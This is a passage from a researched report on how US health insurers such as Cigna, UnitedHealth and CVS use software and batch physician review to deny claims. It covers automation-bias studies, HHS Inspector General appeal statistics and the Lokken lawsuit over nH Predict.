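4. If they do not match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, who can sign denials in batches of up to 50.
5. Cigna notifies the doctor, who can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code or appeal.

In 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of physicians' time in total. One medical director denied about 121,000 of the claims, roughly 40 hours' work at the average speed.

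Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company maintains that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

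Cigna's stronger defence is that little is at stake. In its published account of the process, the company explains that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. It pays 94 percent of the claims automatically. The review takes place after treatment, so it cannot prevent care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim.

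These figures fit ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims that PxDx checked, the software checked about 5 million claims in the two months and approved 4.7 million. Doctors benefit when the approved claims are paid quickly, but quick payment does not depend on how fast a physician signs the 300,000 denials.

In 2014, Cigna was already covering every claim for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating, without looking at the patient's file. The company estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test anyway.

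Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a physician read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Spending that much to avoid a $135 bill would make no financial sense. Batch signing removed most of the expense, and in one document Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would still save about $128 of every $135 it denied.

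Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers who fund their own health plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In a follow-up article, ProPublica noted that the company had not shown how much it saved or passed on. Even without keeping the money, Cigna can benefit if the savings help it retain those clients.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it identified care that was unnecessary or even harmful. He argued that having physicians review each claim by hand would mean hiring many more of them. A physician's reading matters when the list is wrong about a patient, and otherwise adds only cost.

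Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test. It confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. About seven months after the test, an outside physician judged it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had information about van Terheyden's medical history and still repeated the mistake, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the list is wrong.

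Cigna (2023) said in a July news release that its PxDx software is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but PxDx makes no predictions and does not learn from data. So Cigna's physicians could sign without reading even when no AI was involved. Muney said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, which did not tell ProPublica whether it uses one. Patients have since sued Cigna over PxDx.

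### Software that finds the evidence

UnitedHealthcare's Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization tool, which a company committee approved in April 2021, searches a patient's records and points the reviewer to evidence relevant to the request. According to the committee's minutes, which the Senate subcommittee obtained, the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". In internal tests, it cut review time by six to ten minutes per request.

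When committee members asked whether the tool might introduce bias, staff told them that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking that the evidence was acceptable.

Whether saving six to ten minutes per review is good depends on what the reviewer stopped doing. If a review used to take 30 minutes, a reviewer could now complete 20 to 24 a day instead of 16. Patients lose nothing if the reviewer used to spend that time scrolling through faxed pages. But a reviewer who checks only the evidence the software selected can miss what it left out. For example, the tool might highlight a therapist's note that a patient walked 50 metres with a frame, but omit a nurse's note that she fell that night. The reviewer could verify the first note without learning of the second.

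CVS's reviewers could see its models' recommendations, although the company told the subcommittee that it did not direct reviewers to read them or base decisions on them. The subcommittee warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" such recommendations even where software can only approve requests.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

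The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

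Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on human reviewers but doesn't eliminate it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

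Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so they do not show whether people would have done better with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

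Showing evidence for the advice does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

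In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the software was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the software's, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a citation. Still, the result is a reason to worry about tools like UnitedHealthcare's, because a reviewer who verifies that a highlighted passage exists may become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

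Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to a language model's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. An insurer could reduce this effect by having physicians record a decision before they see any forecast or recommendation.

A randomised trial of AI help in reading tissue samples, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), had more reassuring results. The software's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate. However, they could examine the tissue themselves, whereas an insurer's physician cannot examine the patient.

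Adding a person does not always improve on good software either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) studied 70 clinicians who worked with a language model. The clinicians diagnosed better with the model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it for a second opinion. But according to a summary of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026), the combination was not automatically better than the model alone.

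All these studies concern diagnosis, not coverage, and their participants did not benefit from making one kind of mistake rather than another. At an insurer, a physician who accepts a wrong recommendation to refuse care saves the employer money. Participants in the Pakistani trial also had more than 12 minutes per case. Physicians could defer more to the algorithm in coverage review, although an experienced reviewer who applies the same rules every day might resist bad advice better than a doctor facing an unfamiliar case.

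Language models may soon review coverage requests as well as advise human reviewers. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, simulates an insurer's process in which a nurse can approve a request, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. If the same model did both reviews, the second would probably repeat many of the first's mistakes, and requiring two decisions would protect patients much less.

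### How to tell whether a review is real

An insurer can easily measure how long its physicians keep each file open. Cigna already tracked how fast its medical directors cleared PxDx cases and sent them monthly scorecards. For nursing stays, the useful figure is the share of denials made in less time than it takes to read the therapy notes, because a few long reviews can raise the average. A long review may still be poor, but a physician cannot read the file in a few seconds.

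Disagreement rates are more informative, but harder to interpret. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and an attentive reviewer catches four of every five errors, the reviewer would overrule it about four times in 100. If physicians overruled it only twice in 10,000 cases, either the tool is almost perfect or they aren't checking it. For naviHealth, the equivalent rate is how often medical directors approve care for patients whom coordinators refer to them.

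An insurer could separate the two explanations by hiding the recommendation from physicians in a random sample of cases. If they refused 25 percent of 200 files without it and 35 percent of 200 similar files with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. Independent physicians would then have to read the files to find out which set of decisions contained more mistakes.

The public evidence on what reviewers add comes mostly from later checks of insurers' decisions. The wrongful denials in the Inspector General's 2019 sample had already passed through the insurers' own review, so they show some of the errors that reviewers missed or made, but not how many errors reviewers prevented.

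UnitedHealth's own recent audit did not evaluate how reviewers apply UnitedHealthcare's medical policies to patients. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reported in November that the audit had found minor issues in how the insurer develops those policies.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without harming their careers. UnitedHealth Group's evidence on medical directors' pay would rule out a crude bonus for denials, but not a poor appraisal for working slowly or approving too many long stays. It also would not cover the coordinators, who choose which cases the physicians see.

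In March 2026 the court hearing the Lokken case ordered the company to hand over performance reviews and pay data for both groups, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. But it refused the patients' request for all employee disciplinary records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those records might not have settled the matter, since a UnitedHealth personnel director swore that the files generally record a dismissal as a code such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", without the manager's reasons.

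## Which wrong denials come to light

Once a medical director has signed a wrongful denial, the insurer has little reason to look at the case again unless someone outside the company objects. The patient, a relative or a doctor can appeal. Who hears the appeal depends on whether the plan refused to start paying for care or decided to stop.

### Two routes of appeal

A patient whose plan refuses admission to a nursing facility appeals first to the plan. If the plan upholds the refusal, the case goes to the independent review entity, an outside body under contract to Medicare. If the plan reverses it, the patient gets the care and the case ends, so no outsider considers whether the refusal was a mistake.

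A plan that wants to stop paying for a stay issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which the facility must normally give the patient at least two days before payment ends. The patient can appeal directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, whose doctors are paid by Medicare to settle such disputes quickly. Jessica Whitley, medical director at one of these organisations, calls the appeals process "a crucial safeguard" in Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* (2025). But the patient must usually request the review by noon on the day before payment ends, which may be the day after the notice arrives.

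Winning an end-of-stay appeal may protect the patient only briefly, because the plan can issue another notice. Bent won two appeals for her husband and lost the third. After a plan approves admission, facilities send it an average of two to four further requests per stay, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* by LeadingAge, a trade body for non-profit providers of care for older people. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients received another notice after winning, and how soon. Insurers do not have to publish these figures.

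### The Inspector General's count

Much more is known about refusals of admission. For two studies published in June 2026, HHS OIG analysed requests that 19 insurers processed in June 2024. These insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The first three rows of the table give KFF's summary of the findings, and the last row is their product.

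| June 2024, 19 insurers | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversed denials per 1,000 requests | 21 | 72 | 84 |

The 95 percent overturn rate for nursing admissions attracted the most attention. But for every 1,000 requests, insurers reversed about four times as many refusals of long-term hospital care as of nursing admissions, because they had refused far more of the hospital requests. A low overturn rate can therefore accompany many admitted mistakes.

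UnitedHealth received 42 percent of the nursing appeals and reversed 99.7 percent of the denials appealed, according to Healthcare Dive. The other 18 insurers together must have reversed about 92 percent, so high reversal rates were not limited to UnitedHealth. For rehabilitation, HHS OIG found that overturn rates at individual insurers ranged from 14 to 86 percent. These differences could come from the quality of the first review, the patients' needs or how readily an insurer reverses a denial on appeal.

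For-profit insurers also denied more nursing requests than non-profit ones, 13 percent compared with 8 percent, LeadingAge reports. HHS OIG took this as a sign that financial incentives "may be partially driving" the higher rates. The comparison is suggestive, but for-profit and non-profit plans may also enrol different kinds of patients and contract with different facilities.

The insurers and their contractors refused 40 percent of nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Some insurers argued that residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy there. Others suggested that residents with severe cognitive impairment could not "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. A resident may well gain less from therapy than someone recovering from a fall at home, but the insurer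 also saves money by refusing, since the family or Medicaid usually pays for the resident's ordinary care.

### naviHealth's share

naviHealth refused 14 percent of the nursing requests it processed, compared with 11 percent where insurers did the work themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. Since it handled half of all requests, it issued nearly 60 percent of the denials. When patients appealed, the insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's refusals. HHS OIG questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

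LeadingAge goes further and treats the 97 percent as the rate at which contractors' "algorithm or AI tools" get decisions wrong. The HHS OIG study cannot support that, because it records which company refused each request but not what software its staff consulted, and the percentage excludes denials that nobody appealed. The study also covers only admissions, while the dispute about nH Predict is mainly about when payment stops. naviHealth's vice president stated under oath that staff stopped attaching nH Predict printouts to referred nursing requests in May 2023, a year before the month that HHS OIG studied.

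The company's record in other care settings is also evidence against blaming the software. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that naviHealth refused 68 percent of rehabilitation requests and 73 percent of long-term hospital requests. Those are its highest denial rates, and according to the same sworn account, nH Predict, which forecasts length of stay, was not used in either setting.

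The two senators who wrote to UnitedHealthcare argued that the disparities their subcommittee had found "either endure or have grown worse". The insurer's denial rate for nursing admissions was 12.9 percent in June 2024, slightly above the 12.6 percent for 2022. But its rate fell from 71 to 66 percent for rehabilitation and from 84 to 71 percent for long-term hospitals. Comparing one month with a whole year is unreliable, so the safest conclusion is that the rates remained high.

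### How many denials were wrong?

Out of 1,000 refused nursing admissions, patients or their providers appealed 180, and insurers reversed 171. The other 829 comprise nine denials that insurers upheld and 820 that nobody appealed. An estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong therefore depends almost entirely on the 820. Let a be the appeal rate and o the overturn rate, as before, and let u be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, then:

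Share of denials that were wrong = a·o + (1 − a)·u

| Assumption about unappealed denials | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of all requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 171 | 2.1% |
| 11 percent were wrong | 261 | 3.1% |
| Half were wrong | 581 | 7.0% |
| They resemble the appealed ones (95 percent wrong) | 950 | 11.4% |

So the same study is compatible with an error rate among denials of 17 percent or 95 percent. The 11 percent row uses a rate from an earlier HHS OIG audit of all kinds of care. It is not an estimate for nursing admissions, but it shows how much a plausible assumption can change the answer. The last column's denominator is all requests, not just denials. Even if 95 percent of denials were wrong, insurers would have decided almost nine requests in ten correctly, provided their approvals were correct.

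For rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, the same method gives a minimum of about 13 percent of denials. If the unappealed denials resembled the appealed ones, the figures would be 43 and 36 percent.

According to Healthcare Dive, HHS OIG's investigators acknowledged that they cannot tell from their data which denials were inappropriate. The office plans to read a sample of case files for post-acute care, which would replace the assumption about u with evidence.

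### Who appeals

The unappealed denials may have been correct more often than the appealed ones. A doctor with a strong case has more reason to contest a denial, and a family may accept home care because it suits the patient. In that case u would be well below 95 percent.

But people also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that questions about denials made up nearly a third of calls to the charity's helpline last year. Some callers do not know how to begin an appeal, and others cannot wait for the outcome. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, that people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to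 appeal. Their relatives may have to learn the process during a family emergency.

None of this evidence measures how many valid claims patients abandon. People who call a helpline have already found some help, so their calls may be poor evidence about patients who gave up without finding any.

The wait for a decision discourages hospitals as well as patients from appealing. Patients who appealed a refusal of nursing facility care waited about six days for a decision, and 17 percent waited at least ten. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, quotes HHS OIG's warning that these extra days can be a significant cost to hospitals, which receive no separate payment for them. A hospital that could discharge the patient sooner with home visits therefore has a reason to accept the refusal, even if its own staff recommended a nursing facility. Extra days in hospital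 also expose the patient to infections and falls.

Patients sent home may give up a valid claim without deciding to. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients whose plans wrongly refused to cover a nursing stay. The hospital appeals for the 18 who cannot safely go home and sends the other 82 home without appealing. If the insurer reverses all 18 denials, the overturn rate will be 100 percent, but the appeals will have revealed only 18 of the 100 wrong denials.

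Appeal rates were higher for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals than for nursing facilities, perhaps because the hospital patients are sicker and less able to go home. Across all types of care in Medicare Advantage, patients appealed only 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials, according to the KFF figure that Yaver cites. Ziegler (2026), in a law review article, argues that the government should make appeals easier to access and demand more information from insurers.

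### Why a reversal does not prove a mistake

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objects that HHS OIG ignored the reasons for denials. A plan may refuse a request because the hospital left out a therapist's report, then approve it when the report arrives. The reviewer may then have judged the original file correctly. Yaver suggests requiring insurers to explain each reversal, which would separate errors in the first review from billing mistakes and changes in the patient's condition.

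Missing documents do not always excuse the insurer, however. In one case from HHS OIG's 2022 audit, a cancer patient waited five weeks for a scan while the provider sent more information and appealed. OIG's physicians judged that the original request had contained enough evidence. Another insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier botulinum toxin treatment that were already in its file. Insurers could attribute both reversals to new paperwork, even though reading the files more carefully would have prevented the denials.

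KFF offers another explanation. A plan's star ratings suffer if the independent review entity overrules the plan, so it might reverse a denial before the case gets that far, even if it still believes the denial was right.

How much this explains the 95 percent depends on what a lost case costs the plan. Suppose a nursing stay costs the plan $14,000 and sending the appeal onward costs another $500. If the plan expects a 30 percent chance of losing, sending the appeal onward costs it $4,700 on average, plus 30 percent of the damage that a loss would do to its ratings. Reversing the denial saves money only if each loss would do more than $31,000 of damage. If the plan expects a 90 percent chance of losing, reversing saves money once the damage exceeds $1,000. Concern about ratings is therefore most likely to make the plan reverse denials that it already expects the outside reviewer to overturn.

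The companion study also limits how much either explanation can account for. Rehabilitation requests can lack documents too, and losing a rehabilitation case can also hurt the ratings, yet insurers upheld 57 percent of those denials on appeal and 64 percent of denials for long-term hospitals. Insurers may defend these denials more firmly because the care costs more and the admission rules leave more room for argument. Even so, the first review of nursing requests seems unusually weak in some way, since insurers uphold a smaller share of those denials.

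### The lawsuit's 90 percent

The complaint in the Lokken case alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, basing that figure on the reversal of more than nine in ten contested denials. It also alleges that UnitedHealth relies on how few patients appeal, about 0.2 percent.

If the 0.2 percent appeal rate and the 90 percent overturn rate were both right, two of every 1,000 denied patients would appeal and about 1.8 would win. Those appeals would be almost no guide to the other 998 denials, so the lower the appeal rate, the weaker the evidence for a 90 percent error rate. A low appeal rate does support the plaintiffs' argument about incentives, because under the payoff formula the insurer would keep 99.8 percent of the saving from its refusals at these rates.

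An appeal rate of 0.2 percent is much too low for prior approval requests in Medicare Advantage. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that insurers denied 1.5 million such requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of the denials on appeal. Successful appeals alone therefore amounted to nearly 6 percent of denials. Appeals are much rarer when an insurer refuses to pay for care the patient has already had. Insurers denied 56.2 million of those bills that year and reversed 258,524 of the denials on appeal, about 0.5 percent. A figure near 0.2 percent is more plausible for bills than for decisions about a nursing stay.

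Neither allegation measures the software's accuracy. If the software predicts that a patient will need 17 days and the patient needs 30, the forecast is wrong regardless of whether the insurer stops paying or anyone appeals. The 90 percent figure could also be accurate for contested denials even though the forecasts were usually close, if physicians refused care for other reasons. Testing the allegation would require comparing forecasts with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose plans never refused care.

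### Reading a random sample

For its 2022 study, HHS OIG drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, so the selection did not depend on who appealed. It excluded three denials that did not fit the study.

Coding experts then checked the remaining 247 requests against the rules the insurers had cited. If the answer depended on a clinical judgement, a physician read the patient's records. If that physician thought the care was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three discussed the case. The panel had to agree before the office counted the care as necessary. A coding expert also had to confirm that the request met Medicare's other conditions.

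The office estimated that 13.3 percent of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). The procedure probably favors the insurers, because one physician could uphold a denial but three had to agree that it was wrong. The reviewers could also see only the records that the insurers supplied.

The denials were often for mundane reasons. One insurer refused a $112 walking frame to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rule had no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer offered home visits to a patient who had a skin infection and bedsores and could stand for only a few minutes. The physicians judged that the patient qualified for a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer reversed its decision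 on appeal.

By the time the office asked for the files, about three months after the denials, insurers had reversed only about one in five of the wrongful denials (those in cases that met the rules), or 2.8 percent of all denials. Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that was appealed, but most of the affected patients either did not appeal or had not yet obtained a reversal.

Some denials the audit counted may not have violated the insurers' obligations. CMS allowed plans to add their own clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules, and its guidance was too vague to settle some cases. For example, a plan may have been allowed to require an X-ray before a CT scan. Patients in these cases still went without care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered.

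AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small", noting that the office had raised concerns about only 33 of the 247 requests, according to a legal commentary by Pandya. The small sample makes the estimate imprecise, but even the lower end of the wide confidence interval would mean nearly 1,100 wrongful denials in a single week at the 15 insurers.

The 13 percent and 95 percent figures are compatible because they cover different denials. The 13 percent comes from an audit of a random sample of denials for every type of care, including scans, injections and equipment. The 95 percent, from five years later, covers only nursing denials that patients or providers chose to contest. Neither figure gives the share of all nursing denials that are wrong, which would require an audit like the 2022 one limited to nursing requests.

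### How payers find wrongful approvals

An insurer can find care that it should not have approved without anyone complaining. An approved nursing stay produces a bill, new clinical notes and, within days, a continued-stay review at which the insurer can stop paying. A refused stay usually produces no further records for the insurer to check, so if the patient struggles at home without calling a doctor, the insurer's files look the same as if the refusal had been right.

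Insurers also test their approvals systematically. When CVS tested its model, for instance, it estimated the cost of the approvals that its own staff would have refused. To measure wrongful denials in the same way, it would have needed independent physicians to review refused requests, because its staff's past decisions could not reveal the staff's own mistakes.

CVS also tracked the monthly savings from prior authorization. A January 2019 chart covering all its insurance business showed that savings rose with the number of requests it required. An internal email called the tool's ability to take in two years of patient data its "secret sauce", the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found. In a January 2022 exchange about how often staff should refer requests to doctors, a senior CVS employee's manager apparently linked the success of the process to the doctors' denial rate.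 By that measure, a referral that ends in approval looks like a waste of time, though the doctor could equally have prevented a wrongful denial.

The government also measures improper payments more closely than wrongful denials. Each year it estimates the share of traditional Medicare payments that are improper. Its auditors check samples of Medicare Advantage denials, and in 2015 they cited more than half of the contracts they audited for inappropriately refusing requests or payments. But when HHS OIG reported in 2022, CMS did not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from those checks, so an insurer could fail an audit without anyone learning what share of its denials were wrong.

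Estimates of wrongful approvals are still useful. AHIP points to an HHS OIG estimate that Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. That estimate and the 13 percent figure both come from checking cases against the rules, so anyone who accepts one has little reason to dismiss the other. New federal reporting requirements should add counts of denials and appeals by type of care, but no one can tell from counts alone which denials were wrongful.

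### Predicting which patients will appeal

Insurers can also use appeals as a source of data. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare's working group discussed predicting appeals and considered how to collect better clinical information at the start of a request.

At a follow-up meeting on 9 January 2023, staff noted that appeals and reversals were high for all three types of post-acute facility. They ended with a question for later, whether machine learning could compare past appeals with approval requests and flag similar cases. The recap, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, lists the purposes as learning what was driving the trends and finding ways for clinical review to "change the outcome of the appeal".

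On a charitable reading, the group wanted to use appeals as evidence of mistakes. If denials were often reversed when a certain kind of note had been missing, reviewers could ask for that note before denying a request. Patients, including those who would never have appealed, would get a correct answer sooner. The group's interest in naviHealth's checklist, which reduced the need for follow-up questions, supports this reading.

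The subcommittee's staff suspected that the company would correct only the denials that patients were likely to appeal. Predicting whether an appeal would succeed requires information about the patient's need for care, but a prediction of whether the patient will appeal might depend on whether a daughter handles the paperwork or the hospital has a team that contests refusals.

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies coverage to 200 patients, of whom 100 have a 40 percent chance of appealing and 100 have a 5 percent chance. It can expect 45 appeals and will lose them all. If it corrects only the denials of the 100 patients most likely to appeal, it can expect five appeals. Successful appeals fall by 89 percent, but wrongful denials fall by only half. A regulator who judged the insurer by its appeals would greatly overestimate the improvement.

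The phrase about changing the outcome of an appeal could also mean that the company hoped to write denials that would be upheld on appeal. Humana had revised its decision templates partly for that purpose. It is unclear from the UnitedHealthcare emails which meaning the group intended, or whether anyone built the model.

The 2024 figures offer a little evidence about what followed. In June, UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the contested nursing denials, so it had not learned to make its refusals survive appeal. It also received 42 percent of all such appeals across the 19 insurers, so if it was already correcting the denials likely to be appealed, it was still missing many.

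## Lawsuits over algorithmic denials

An appeal can restore one patient's coverage, but it does not show how an insurer uses its software in thousands of other cases. Since 2023, patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna to find out and to seek damages. These suits are proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. So far, judges have mostly ruled on which claims the patients may bring and which documents the insurers must hand over.

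### Why patients rarely get to court

A Medicare Advantage member who is refused benefits normally has to finish Medicare's own appeals before suing in federal court, a requirement called exhaustion. After the early stages, the case goes to an administrative law judge, who works for the federal health department, and then to the Medicare Appeals Council.

The rule keeps small disputes about medical records out of courts that would decide them slowly and expensively. But it works against patients whose denials were plainly wrong. Patients who win an appeal get the coverage and have nothing left to seek in federal court, and those who lose arrive there with several official findings that the insurer was right. The process is also slow. Frances Walter waited more than a year for a judge to find that her insurer owed her three weeks of care.

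Even a patient who wins an appeal outright gets only the coverage the plan denied. Suppose a plan wrongly stops covering a woman's nursing stay ten days early. If she stays and pays for those days herself, an appeal could recover about $5,200 at traditional Medicare's prices. If she goes home, falls and breaks her other hip, she has no nursing bill to recover, and the appeal cannot compensate her for the fracture.

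State law might otherwise fill the gap, because many states let policyholders sue an insurer that refuses a claim in bad faith and recover money for the resulting harm. Congress closed most of that route for Medicare Advantage. Medicare's standards for the plans override, or preempt, state laws except those on licensing and on whether insurers can pay their debts. Preemption spares national insurers from following fifty sets of coverage rules, but Congress did not replace the lost state remedies with damages under federal law.

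The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) has a similar effect on patients in most private employers' health plans. They can sue under ERISA for the benefits due under the plan or for "equitable" relief, such as an order that the insurer stop a practice. In Aetna Health v. Davila (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled that ERISA displaced two patients' suits under Texas law. One of them had left the hospital after a Cigna nurse refused to approve a longer stay, and later returned with complications.

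A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a $350 blood test can win $350, perhaps with legal fees. Few lawyers would take that case for one person, so patients' lawyers bring class actions.

### A promise in the plan documents

Lokken's estate and the other patients brought seven claims against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company asked the court to dismiss all seven, arguing that the patients had not exhausted their appeals and that the Medicare Act preempted their claims. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim excused the patients from finishing their appeals but dismissed five claims as preempted, including those for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith. He let the patients proceed with their claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which forbids one side to deprive the other of what the contract promised.

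The contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits, said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Lokken needed more therapy. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the contract claims did not require the judge to rule on matters that Medicare regulates. The claims under state laws against unfair insurance practices did require this, because Medicare's standards leave no part of coverage decisions to the states.

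The lawsuit is narrower than the public argument about it because the patients have to prove that software replaced the promised staff, not that the insurer refused care they needed. A patient whose physician misread her chart without seeing a forecast has no claim in this case, however badly she was hurt, but she might have one if the software had ended her coverage on the right day, even though she would have lost little.

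UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to reconsider. He refused, but confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of the Evidence of Coverage. An insurer that had made no such promise would be harder to sue, so companies may leave such promises out of new plan documents. Exhaustion could also become an issue again, since UnitedHealth included it among the 23 defences in its formal answer of March 2025.

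### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

In August 2025, UnitedHealth proposed splitting discovery, when each side must disclose evidence, into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the cases of the patients named in the suit. The company would then ask the court to rule in its favor, and wider disclosure would follow only if the patients' claims survived. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles the case's pretrial disputes, refused. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court expected the split to cause delay, duplicated work and arguments over which stage each request belonged to.

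The company's plan had some merit because it might have produced an early ruling on whether software decided anyone's case. But the ruling would have covered only a handful of patients, and those patients would have argued the question with little evidence about how naviHealth instructed its staff.

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, Elkins decided which documents the patients could have.

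| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Design goals, expected benefits, internal analyses and the names of its developers | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care, and documents on buying naviHealth for that purpose | Overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Reviews and pay of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all employees |
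| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Government inquiries | Those into AI or post-acute decisions | Those on other subjects |
| Care settings | Policies and training for nursing facilities since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals |

The design documents are the most directly relevant to the claims, because Elkins expressly included material on whether the company built nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth had also wanted to disclose nothing from before July 2019, when it says it began using the software. Elkins set the start date for the nursing policies at January 2017 so that the patients could compare practice before and after the company began using it.

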